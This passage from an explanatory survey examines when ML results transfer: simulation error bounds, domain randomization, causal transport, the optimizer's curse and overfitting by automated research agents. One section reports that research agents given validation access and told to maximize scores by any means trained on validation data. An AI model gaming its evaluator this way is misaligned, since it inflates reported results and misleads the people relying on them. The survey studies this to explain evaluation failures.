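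|V_simulator − V_real| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses ε_T/2 in place of δ in the second term, because ε_T sums the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities and so counts any misplaced probability twice.

To derive the bound, let e be the largest error in value at any state. The current reward adds at most ε_R to it. The simulator may also put a share δ of the probability on a worthless next state instead of a perfect one, which adds at most γδ/(1 − γ). Finally, the value of the next state may itself be wrong by up to e, which adds γe. So

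e ≤ ε_R + γδ/(1 − γ) + γe

and solving for e gives the lemma.

The quantity 1/(1 − γ), known as the horizon, is roughly the number of steps that matter. Errors in a simulator's rewards cause an error in a policy's value that grows in proportion to the horizon. Errors in its dynamics cause one that grows with the square of the horizon, because a wrong transition can happen at any step and affect all the rewards after it. With γ = 0.9, the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90, so a simulator that misplaces 0.1% of the transition probability gets a policy's value wrong by at most 0.09 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 9,900, and the same simulator can be wrong by as much as 9.9 out of 100.

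At long horizons the bound soon becomes meaningless. Lobel and Parr trace this to the proof, which adds a fresh error of δ at every step, even for the share of cases where simulation and reality have already diverged. They instead follow the share that has not yet diverged, which is at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps. When the rewards are exact, this gives

|V_simulator − V_real| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

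The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99, where the highest possible value is 100.

| Misplaced probability δ | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

No bound based on δ alone can be tighter than Lobel and Parr's, because they construct a case that reaches it exactly. The case has one state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and another that gives no reward. The policy always stays in the rewarding state in one environment, but in the other it has probability δ at each step of moving to the unrewarding state, where it then remains.

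The lemma compares the same policy in two environments. Lobel and Parr double its bound to get a bound on the regret of the policy that is best in the simulator, by the same argument that led to 2ε. With δ = 0.1%, that policy may be up to 18 points worse in the real environment than the best policy there.

Simulation cannot check the assumed size of δ. Because δ is a maximum, measuring it requires real transitions from every state and action, including those a careful engineer would avoid. A policy may do much better than the bound if it never visits the states where the simulator is inaccurate.

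### Training across many simulators

Domain randomization is a common way to avoid relying on one simulator. Engineers vary friction, mass and other properties from one simulated episode to the next and train a policy that does well on average. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* that this can work without any real data. They assume that one of M simulators matches reality exactly and that nobody knows which.

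The argument starts from a comparison policy that loses at most C in every simulator, relative to the best policy for that simulator. The randomized policy has the best average across the M simulators, so its total loss is no more than the comparison policy's, which is at most MC. No loss can be negative, so the randomized policy loses at most MC in any one simulator, including the one that matches reality. With 10 simulators and a comparison policy that never loses more than 5 points, the randomized policy loses at most 50.

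A good comparison policy first works out which simulator it is in and then acts accordingly. That requires memory of what has happened so far in the episode, and without it a policy can lose an amount proportional to the length of the episode. With memory, the loss over H steps is at most of the order of

D √(M³ H log(MH))

where D limits the expected number of steps it takes to get from any state to any other. If H is four times as large, this total roughly doubles, so the loss per step halves. Chen, Hu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case every policy loses at least on the order of √(DMH).

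If every two simulators differ noticeably in at least one situation, the policy can quickly tell them apart, so the loss grows much more slowly, as a power of log H. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) reduces that growth from log³ H to log H.

Tests in simulation can't show that any of the simulators matches reality. When engineers draw properties from continuous ranges, Chen, Hu and colleagues assume only that a positive share of the simulators is close to reality. But the main term of their bound is divided by that share, so widening the ranges can make the bound looser. For example, doubling the range of each of five properties cuts the share to 1/32 of its previous value, which makes the main term 32 times as large if nothing else changes.

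Closeness doesn't guarantee safety either. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet the policy trained with domain randomization breaks a safety limit in the real environment. The simulation lemma still holds, since the policy's real cost is only slightly higher than its simulated cost, but even a slight excess breaks a strict limit. An engineer who knew the maximum error would have to lower the simulated limit by that amount.

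Recent theory has focused on using some target data to choose which simulators to train on. Fickinger and colleagues study a method that fits the distribution of simulator properties to recordings from the real system. They prove that the fitted distribution converges on the true properties as recordings accumulate, assuming that the true properties lie within the simulator's range and that no other distribution would predict the recorded situations equally well. For example, if a robot never slipped in the recordings, several values of friction may fit them, and more recordings without slipping would not show which value is right.

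Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, show how fast real experiments can reduce the loss in a simple class of systems, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. They run N experiments on the real system, estimate its parameters, and design a controller for parameters drawn at random from the region around the estimate where the true ones probably lie. For large enough N, the controller's excess cost falls as 1/N, and no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor.

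Treating the estimate as exact also achieves this rate, but it can do badly when there are few experiments. Designing for the worst case in the region can work with fewer experiments, but its bound is looser when there are many. In all three methods, N is the number of experiments on the real system, so running the simulator for longer does not increase it.

*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) addresses a different step, finding the controller with the lowest average cost across the sampled systems. Its algorithm lowers that average at every iteration and keeps the controlled systems stable. Under a further condition on the shape of the cost function, it converges to the best controller at a geometric rate. These results make the search in the source reliable, but they do not show that the sampled systems resemble the target. The paper leaves guarantees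 for limited data and for nonlinear systems to future work.

### When the environments share causal mechanisms

Sometimes an experimenter knows what differs between source and target and can correct for it. Suppose a change to a coding agent adds 2 points on short tasks and loses 1 point on long ones. In the source benchmark, 80% of tasks are short, so the average gain is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 points. In the target, 30% are short, so the change loses 0.1 points on average (0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1). The average effect is zero when a third of the tasks are short. The experimenter can work this out by counting the short tasks in the target, without testing the change there.

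Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the general rule, called a transport formula:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is a characteristic such as task length, and do(x) means that someone sets x deliberately instead of observing it. P refers to the source and P* to the target. The formula takes the effect within each group from the source and the size of each group from the target.

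To show when the formula is valid, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a selection diagram. It has an arrow from each cause to its effects, plus a square node marked S pointing at each variable whose mechanism might differ between the environments. In the example, an S node points at task length but none points at the score, which means the change is assumed to have the same effect on short tasks in both environments, and likewise on long ones. If the target also used a different programming language, the score might need an S node too, and the +2 and −1 might not carry over.

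Results from the source benchmark cannot justify leaving that arrow out, and sometimes even observations from the target cannot show where an S node belongs. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a treatment tested in Los Angeles that researchers want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect depends on age, and is the same in both cities for people of the same age, the researchers should reweight the results by age. But suppose they recorded language skill instead, which reflects age but has no influence on the treatment's effect. The recorded data would then fit two explanations for a difference in skill between the cities. Their residents could differ in age, in which case the results may need reweighting, or people of the same age could have different skills, in which case the Los Angeles result applies unchanged.

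The same thing could happen with the coding agent. Say the target's log marks only 30% of tasks as short. If the tasks really are longer, the expected effect is −0.1. But if they are the same tasks as in the source and the log counts the agent's standing instructions as part of each task's length, the effect is still +1.4.

The formula also changes when x affects z. A modification that makes the agent write longer answers changes the mix of answer lengths, so the weights must reflect how long answers would be in the target with the modification in place. Pearl and Bareinboim give the medical example of a drug that acts partly through a biological marker such as cholesterol. Under certain causal assumptions, they can obtain the weights without a new trial by observing patients in the target who already take the drug.

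For more complicated diagrams, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that always finds a transport formula if one exists and otherwise reports that none does. Its answer is only as reliable as the diagram, which someone has to draw from knowledge of the problem. If every variable has an S node, no experimental finding from the source can help. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because an explicit assumption attracts criticism.

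### When a relationship holds in several environments

If nobody can draw the diagram, an experimenter with several source environments can look for relationships that stay the same in all of them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this idea into a statistical method, known as invariant causal prediction. It takes a list of variables that might explain an outcome and works as follows:

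1. For each subset of the variables, test whether the outcome depends on that subset in the same way in every environment.
2. Discard the subsets that fail the test.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

For example, suppose the outcome is the final accuracy of a training run, the environments are several datasets, and the variables are the network's depth, its learning rate and its loss after one minute. If the only subsets that pass are {depth, learning rate} and {depth, early loss}, the method reports depth, the only variable in both.

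If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95%, every variable the method reports is a direct cause. The method reports only variables that appear in every subset that passes the test. The full set of direct causes passes with probability at least 95%, and when it does, no variable outside that set can be reported.

The method may miss causes, and it finds none when there is only one environment. The empty subset then passes because there is nothing to compare, so no variable is in every subset that passes. New environments can reveal more causes by ruling out more subsets.

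The guarantee requires that the environments differ only in ways that do not change the mechanism that produces the outcome. Applying the result to the target requires assuming the same about the target. Data from the source environments can show that a relationship is not stable, but a relationship that held in ten environments may still change in the eleventh.

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables, which raw images do not provide. Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to learn suitable features from the data. It looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. A cow's shape should pass this test, while the grass behind it should fail if some environments show cows on beaches.

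The theory is much less favorable than that example suggests. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes the method with unlimited data from each environment. In the paper's linear model, the method finds the ideal classifier only if there are more training environments than features whose relation to the label varies. With 20 such features, it needs at least 21 environments. With fewer environments, it relies on the unstable features, and some classifier that uses only those features has a lower training error than the ideal one.

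In the nonlinear case, they prove that a classifier can almost perfectly satisfy the method's objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal classifier on the training data, yet be wrong nearly every time in an environment where the unstable correlations reverse. They extend these results to several similar methods.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) finds that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can miss the intended invariances even on very simple problems. It can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training, which minimizes the average error and ignores where the data came from. It is also very sensitive to which examples are in the sample. According to the summary of this research in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026), also constraining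 how much information the features carry can help in classification, but only under additional assumptions.

Even a predictor that uses only true causes can lose to one that doesn't. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, explain this with an outcome that has two causes, only one of which the learner can observe:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

The learner has data on C₂ and X but not C₁. X carries information about the missing cause, C₁, although X does not cause Y. If every variable and noise term has a variance of 1, the best predictor using only C₂ has a mean squared error of 2, and adding X lowers it to 1.5.

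Which predictor does better in a new environment depends on what changes. If the average of C₁ rises by 2, the cause-only predictor's error rises to 6, while the error of the predictor that also uses X rises to 2.5. If instead the variance of the measurement noise in X rises by 4, the cause-only predictor's error stays at 2 and the other's rises to 2.5. This may help explain why, in studies Zuo and Wang cite, predictors restricted to causes often failed to beat ordinary training on real data.

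Zuo and Wang propose looking at unlabeled data from the target before deciding whether to use X. Extra noise in X, for instance, raises its variance and weakens its correlation with C₂. Their method learns from several training environments which of these changes mean that X has become unreliable. It beat fixed choices of variables in simulations and in two applications, although the gains on census income data were small. They also prove that a change in C₁ and a change in X can sometimes affect the unlabeled data in the same way, even though different predictors work best after each. In that case, no summary of those data can show which predictor to use.

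## Why do the best source scores shrink in the target?

The candidate with the best source score usually does worse in the target than that score suggests. Its score may have been partly luck, the search may have adapted to the evaluator's particular test cases, or the candidate may have a real advantage that exists only in the source. Retesting the candidate in the source with new random seeds and new test cases can reveal the first two problems, but only data from the target can show that a real advantage doesn't carry over.

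### The highest score is usually a lucky one

Suppose three candidates are all worth zero, and the evaluator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks the top scorer should expect its true value to be 0.85 below its score. James Smith and Robert Winkler used this example when they introduced the optimizer's curse in 2006, according to the reference article *Optimizer's curse*. The effect, also called the winner's curse or the selection effect, grows with the number of candidates. The highest of 100 such scores averages 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.2.

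The disappointment is smaller when the candidates' true values are further apart, because luck then has less effect on which one scores highest. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse" (2007) replaces some simulated figures affected by a programming error but confirms this pattern.

If every candidate's score is equally noisy, the top scorer is still the best choice, and the only mistake is to believe its score. But hill-climbing can do damage when most proposed changes are harmful. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, consider a change that lowers true performance by one standard deviation of the noise. It will appear to help about 16% of the time. When it does, its score overstates its true effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so a loss of 1 looks like a gain of 0.53. A loop that keeps accepting such changes gets steadily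 worse, even though each one is logged as an improvement.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. They checked the results on 600 held-out questions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. When the loop selected on 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The larger sets made the scores more accurate but led to better instructions on only one of the two tasks in that comparison.

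A stronger search may gain more from luck than a weaker one. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares random search with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, for designing the internal rewards that help an agent learn. CMA-ES reached a top score of 0.707 during the search, against 0.610 for random search. The researchers retested three finalists from each method with new random seeds. The scores of all the CMA-ES finalists fell and those of all the random-search finalists rose, which left random search ahead by 0.632 to 0.596. The optimizer's curse would explain the falls but not the rises, and the paper notes that the new seeds may have suited the two groups differently.

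### Reusing one evaluator

A search that uses its earlier scores can inflate later ones much further than luck alone would. For example, suppose an experimenter submits 1,000 sets of random guesses to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The best set will score about 51.6%. If the experimenter then reverses every set that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer to each question, it will score about 60% on this test but still only 50% on new questions. This works because each score contains a little information about the hidden answers, and the majority vote combines it. The example is a version of an attack that Blum and Hardt (2015) designed in *The Ladder* for the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions.

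*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork et al., 2014) sets out the general problem. The number of test cases needed to score k candidates accurately grows only as log k if the experimenter fixes them all in advance, but it can grow as √k in the worst case if each candidate may depend on earlier scores. Going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) shows that a test set can stay reliable for longer if the experimenter consults it only through an algorithm that limits what each answer reveals.

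Adaptation doesn't always take many trials. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to estimate an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models, and the researchers withheld those of a seventh. As the agent tried 34 methods, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00. There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks out of 107, so it isn't surprising that one of them reproduced six known scores almost exactly.

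### Advantages that exist only in the source

A candidate's gain in the source environment can also be real but fail to transfer. For example, switching off mixup helped the ten-class image classifier but not the hundred-class one. A large source score can therefore combine a real gain that transfers, a real gain that doesn't, and luck.

### How much of the winner's lead carries over?

A simple model puts these causes together. Suppose the source scores and target values of the candidates are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and they have a linear relationship with correlation ρ. Let σ_T be the standard deviation of the candidates' target values. The expected gain follows in three steps:

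1. If a candidate's source score is z standard deviations above average, its expected target value is ρσ_T z above average.
2. The best of n independent candidates has an average z of κ_n, the expected maximum of n standard normal variables.
3. The experimenter picks the winner from its source score alone, so step 1 still applies to it, and its expected target gain over the average candidate is

ρ σ_T κ_n

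For 100 candidates, κ_n is about 2.5. With a correlation of 0.54, the source winner should be about 1.35 standard deviations better than the average candidate in the target. The best candidate in the target should be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the expected target regret is about 1.15 standard deviations. In general, the expected regret is (1 − ρ)σ_T κ_n. Testing 1,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the expected gain to 1.75 and the regret to 1.49, because the best available candidate improves faster than the chosen one.

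Hu and Tang derive the same formula for the case where noise is the only problem. They point out that it is the breeder's equation, which plant and animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in the offspring.

The correlation ρ is the product of a noise part and an environment part, provided that the noise is unrelated to target performance:

ρ = √( V / (V + σ²/k) ) × ρ_env

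Here V is the variance of true source performance across candidates, σ² is the variance of the noise in one run, k is the number of runs per candidate, and ρ_env is the correlation between true performance in the source and in the target. More runs bring the square root closer to 1 but don't change ρ_env.

Cases with the same correlation of 0.54 can therefore need different remedies. The table gives the expected target gain, in standard deviations, for the best of 100 candidates.

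| Noise part × environment part, with one run | 1 run each | 10 runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × 0.9 (noisy evaluator, similar target) | 1.35 | 2.08 | 2.26 |
| 0.9 × 0.6 (precise evaluator, different target) | 1.35 | 1.49 | 1.50 |

An experimenter with a budget of 1,000 runs could also test 1,000 candidates once each. The expected gain would be 1.75 in both cases, which is worse than repeating runs on fewer candidates when the evaluator is noisy, but better when the main problem is the environment.

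Real searches depart from the model in several ways. Hill-climbing produces candidates that resemble one another, so 100 of them vary less than 100 independent draws would. Rerunning a candidate on the same test cases averages out the randomness of training, but only new cases can average out the luck of getting cases that suit it. The bell curve fits worst at the top of the ranking. If a bug in the evaluator gives one candidate a perfect score, that candidate wins, even though its score is no evidence of its value in the target.

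### A search on 36 drug properties

*Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain from an automated search remains on held-out molecules. Agents tried to improve a program that predicts 36 properties of molecules, or endpoints, from three benchmark suites. One example is how quickly the liver clears a drug. In separate searches, the agents could change only how the molecules were described, only the model's code, or only the training data. After each search, the researchers froze the configuration with the best validation score, retrained it and scored it once on molecules whose answers the search had never used.

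The gains below are averages relative to a strong baseline, so 0.041 means an improvement of 4.1%.

| Suite (number of endpoints) | What the agents changed | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC (22) | Model code | 0.041 | 0.003 |
| TDC (22) | Training data | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| MoleculeNet (10) | Model code | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Polaris (4) | Model code | 0.066 | 0.042 |
| Polaris (4) | Training data | 0.022 | −0.019 |

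The largest gain on TDC almost disappeared on the held-out molecules. Ning and colleagues attribute this to picking the best of 100 trials on small validation sets, but their record of the search only partly fits that explanation. At the first snapshot they retained, the gain was already 0.021 on validation and −0.014 on the held-out molecules. Between then and the final choice, the validation gain rose by 0.020 and the held-out gain by 0.017. Most of the later progress therefore carried over, and nearly all of the gap was already present at that first snapshot. If the gap came from selecting the luckiest trial, it should have widened as trials accumulated.

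An error that affects every candidate equally could produce this pattern. For example, if the baseline happened to do unusually badly on the validation molecules, every gain over it would look too large by the same amount. Hu and Tang include such a shared error in their model, where it inflates the reported gain without changing which candidate wins.

On Polaris, the agents added training measurements from outside sources, after a filter removed every molecule that also appeared in the test. The new data improved results on validation but worsened them on the held-out molecules. Ning and colleagues conclude that the added measurements came from laboratory tests that didn't match the ones in the benchmark. With only four endpoints, chance may have contributed too.

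Still, the searches were useful. When the researchers chose the type of change for each endpoint by its validation gain, the held-out gains averaged 0.013 on TDC, 0.011 on MoleculeNet and 0.042 on Polaris. Results varied widely between endpoints. For one measure of absorption, a validation gain of 0.131 became a loss of 0.090 on held-out data. For predicting which drugs a particular liver enzyme breaks down, new data produced a gain of 0.225 in validation and 0.172 on held-out data.

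### Research agents in machine learning competitions

*MLE-bench* (2024) tests AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. An agent earns a medal if its submission would have placed high enough on the private leaderboard, which Kaggle reveals when the competition ends. The benchmark doesn't use the public leaderboard because competitors sometimes overfit to it.

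An agent typically writes many solutions and submits the one with the best validation score. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured how many medals agents lose by choosing this way. On a smaller version of the benchmark, the best agent won a medal in 47.7% of attempts. Choosing among the same solutions by test score would have raised the agents' medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Using test scores to guide the whole search raised them by 9.4 to 16.6 points. For two of the four agents, using test scores only for the final choice helped as much as using them throughout the search, so these agents had found good solutions but not submitted them. Submitting the three solutions with the best validation scores, and counting the best result, recovered about 10 points.

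Part of that gap is itself a selection effect. When a solution is chosen for having the highest test score, that same score is inflated by luck on the test set, and no legitimate way of choosing could match it.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer system, suggests that most of the problem was noise. The agents no longer measured their own performance. A separate program scored every solution on the same hidden data, and the researchers chose the final solution using another set of data kept out of the search. The agents' average position on the human leaderboards rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. When agents scored themselves, it stayed at about the 57th. The chosen solution was about 4 percentile points below the one with the best test score, though this figure isn't comparable with Toledo and colleagues' medal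 rates.

Choosing the final solution with unseen data made little difference, though it should have helped a lot if the agents had been adapting to the hidden search data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the decline in earlier work came from inconsistent evaluation, including lucky splits of the data and bugs that produced perfect scores. They expect that real overfitting could still become a problem with more computing power.

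Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (2026) also finds that agents' average hidden-test results kept improving over 24 hours on 29 research tasks, even though the agents saw only validation scores. Models that submitted more often did slightly worse on average, but the correlation was weak (−0.26).

### Rankings have often survived heavy reuse

Human researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years, and this has done less damage than the worst-case theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) splits the drop in scores on a new test set into three parts: adaptation to the old test set, a difference between the two sets of images, and random sampling error. The rebuilt ImageNet test set had 10,000 new images, so sampling error was too small to explain the lower scores.

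To separate the effect of researchers adapting to the old test set from the effect of harder images in the new one, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. If adaptation had been the main cause, newer models should have lost more on the new test, but they lost less. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, one early model scored 88.5% on the old test and 77.5% on the new one, while the best recent model scored 98.4% and 95.5%. The recent model was therefore 9.9 points better on the old test and 18 points better on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

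Roelofs and co-authors examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions in 2019 and found little sign of substantial overfitting to the public leaderboards. One exception is a competition to detect Higgs bosons, described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), in which the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. The team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, which is close to what an automated experimenter does.

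Later evidence on language models is mixed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds that most models do worse on reworded benchmark questions, but their ranking stays largely the same. The ranking was much less stable in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, where the task itself changed.

### When should automated search worry us more?

One explanation for the good record is that successful methods are simple to describe. If 20 bits are enough to specify the winner, there are only about a million possible winners, and the search cannot overfit more than picking the best of a million fixed candidates would. With 5,000 test cases, the usual bound gives a 95% probability that every accuracy score is within 4.2 percentage points of its true value.

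*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested this idea on AI research agents working with eight datasets. Validation and held-out results stayed close throughout. A fresh agent given only a 32-token summary of the winning strategy, without access to the validation data, matched the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints. So automated search does not always overfit, even over several hundred trials.

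The result changed when the researchers gave the agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Some agents had trained on the validation data. The conditions that kept human benchmarks reliable therefore don't hold for an experimenter that can read or influence its evaluator.

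Detailed feedback is another danger. Blum and Hardt attribute the good record to researchers responding mainly to clear improvements over the current best, so that they learn little from most scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports several criteria, because many more candidates can then be the best at something. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size still grows as log k with the number of submissions k. But if the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k, the required size grows as √k.

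Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions each. The attacker reached a false first place in 95% of trials on average when it saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, compared with 49% when it saw only new records in the overall score. These attacks were deliberate, and they leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But an automated experimenter that reads a full breakdown of task scores after every trial gets the more dangerous kind of feedback.

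The size of the evaluation and the spacing of the candidates also matter. If a model is right 80% of the time, its score has a standard error of 0.4 points on 10,000 images, compared with 10 points on 16 questions. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, so small errors could hardly change their overall order. The order was less secure at the top, where the first and fourth models, at 82.9% and 82.5%, both scored 72.2% on the new images and moved to third and first, respectively. An automated search often ends with a choice among candidates that are just as close. In the formula above, a standard deviation of 10 points among the candidates and 0.4 points of noise give a noise part of almost 1. If the candidates' standard deviation is also 0.4 points, the noise part falls to 0.71, even with the same evaluator.

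## Do training recipes found on small models work on larger ones?

Many training recipes found on small models also help larger ones, but the gain can shrink, and some settings that help a small model harm a large one. Researchers search for recipes on small models because the compute needed for a training run rises quickly with model size. If the training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. Whether a gain carries over to a larger model is a question of external validity, and researchers have tested it for optimizers, combinations of settings, ways of selecting data and changes to a network's architecture.

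### Lion and funnel selection

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated search for a better optimizer. The search found Lion, which Google has since used in its search advertising. Each candidate was a short program that computes an update to a network's weights from the weights and their gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each weight. The search started with 1,000 copies of AdamW, the standard optimizer. It repeatedly picked two programs at random, copied the better one, made a random change to the copy and removed the oldest program.

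The researchers scored each program by using it to train a small model, which took less than 20 minutes on one chip. One search ran on 100 chips for about three days and scored 20,000 to 30,000 programs. They wanted the optimizer for training runs that could be more than 10,000 times as large as the ones used for scoring.

Chen and colleagues checked the best programs from each of their optimizer searches on a task about 500 times as large as the small ones used in the search. In one search, results on the larger task began to get worse after about 15% of the search, while the score on the small task kept rising. They call this meta-overfitting, and the small-task score alone could not have shown when to stop. In another search, it began only after about 90%, and that search produced a better program for the larger task. Across 50 searches, those that meta-overfitted later tended to find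 optimizers that generalized better.

The researchers therefore added a series of larger tests, called funnel selection. Programs that did well on the small task went on to a task ten times as large, and only those that beat the baseline there went on to a third task, a hundred times as large as the first. Suppose a test takes 1 unit of compute on the small task, 10 on the second and 100 on the third. Testing 1,000 programs on the first task, 20 on the second and 3 on the third would take 1,000 + 200 + 300 = 1,500 units, whereas testing all 1,000 on the third would take 100,000. The drawback is that funnel selection discards any program that does badly on the small task, even if it would do well on the large one.

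Finally, they simplified the winner by removing steps that made no difference to the results. What remained was Lion. If g is the current gradient and m is a running average of past gradients, then at each step

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Lion subtracts the learning rate times u from the weights. Since every entry of u is +1 or −1, every weight moves by the same amount, apart from a small term that shrinks the weights. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two.

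Lion worked on tasks far larger than those in the search, but its advantage varied. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of a vision model with 87 million parameters by 2 percentage points and that of a smaller one by 0.6. When models first trained on a much larger image collection, the gain on ImageNet fell from 0.78 points at 305 million parameters to 0.26 points at 1.9 billion. (The largest models also used more images and a different baseline optimizer, so size may not be the only reason.)

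Results on text were also mixed. On a collection of books, Lion reached the same quality as AdamW 1.5 times as fast with 336 million parameters and twice as fast with 731 million. But on a far larger dataset, models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters predicted text equally well with Lion and with the baseline optimizer. The models trained with Lion did slightly better on other language tasks. On those that involved generating text, they scored an average of 1.0 point higher at the smallest size and 0.6 points higher at the largest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Lion's advantage is not statistically significant on some large datasets, and that it shrinks with small batches or when researchers heavily alter the training images.

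In the survey *Navigating LLM Valley*, Ranganath (2026) reports that AdamW is still the usual optimizer for large language models and lists Lion among the alternatives. Papers that propose new optimizers differ in model size, data and tuning effort, so it is hard to tell whether a gain comes from the new optimizer or from a badly tuned baseline. Ranganath warns that reported gains may shrink in fairer or larger comparisons.

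*OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared optimizers on language models from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with four architectures and texts from 256 to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) long. No optimizer was best on every measure, and the rankings changed with model size, text length and type of task. Optimizers that save memory by aggressively compressing what they store did very well on short texts but much worse on longer and more complex inputs, so a search that used only short texts could easily choose one of them. Optimizers that treat each layer's weights as a matrix, such as Muon, transferred most reliably across architectures and tasks, but each step took much more computation.

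### Twenty changes from a 12-layer model

Karpathy tested his autoresearch loop on nanochat, his project for training small language models. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog post relaying his account, reports that over about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes to a 12-layer model and found about 20 that lowered its loss on held-out text. Karpathy then applied all the successful changes to a 24-layer model, which Fortune (2026) describes as larger but still fairly small.

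The test at 24 layers also used a different measure of success from the loss the agent had optimized. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the project measures how long eight graphics processors take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on CORE, an average of 22 tests. The 20 changes cut that time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, about 11%, so they still helped with the larger model and the new measure. Trying all 700 changes at 24 layers would have taken about two months on the same machine.

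Because Karpathy tested the 20 changes together, the result doesn't show which of them transferred. The total saving was about 13 minutes. Each change may have saved about 40 seconds, or ten may have saved 100 seconds each while the other ten added 20 seconds each. In the second case, half of the agent's findings would be wrong at 24 layers, and removing those changes would save another three minutes. Checking each change by leaving it out of a separate run would take about 36 hours in total, and differences of a few seconds would be hard to tell from noise.

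In a comment on Hacker News, Karpathy wrote that a second round had cut the time further, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. For that round, he told the agent to take ideas from a related project on fast training. Some of the changes that helped were new pieces of architecture that the agent had to program, not just different values for existing settings.

METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, counts the nanochat speedups among anecdotes about AI's contributions to research. The speedups are also smaller than some gains that people made on the same leaderboard. For example, a change of training dataset cut the leaderboard time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours just before the agent's first round, according to the copy of the project's documentation on GitLink.

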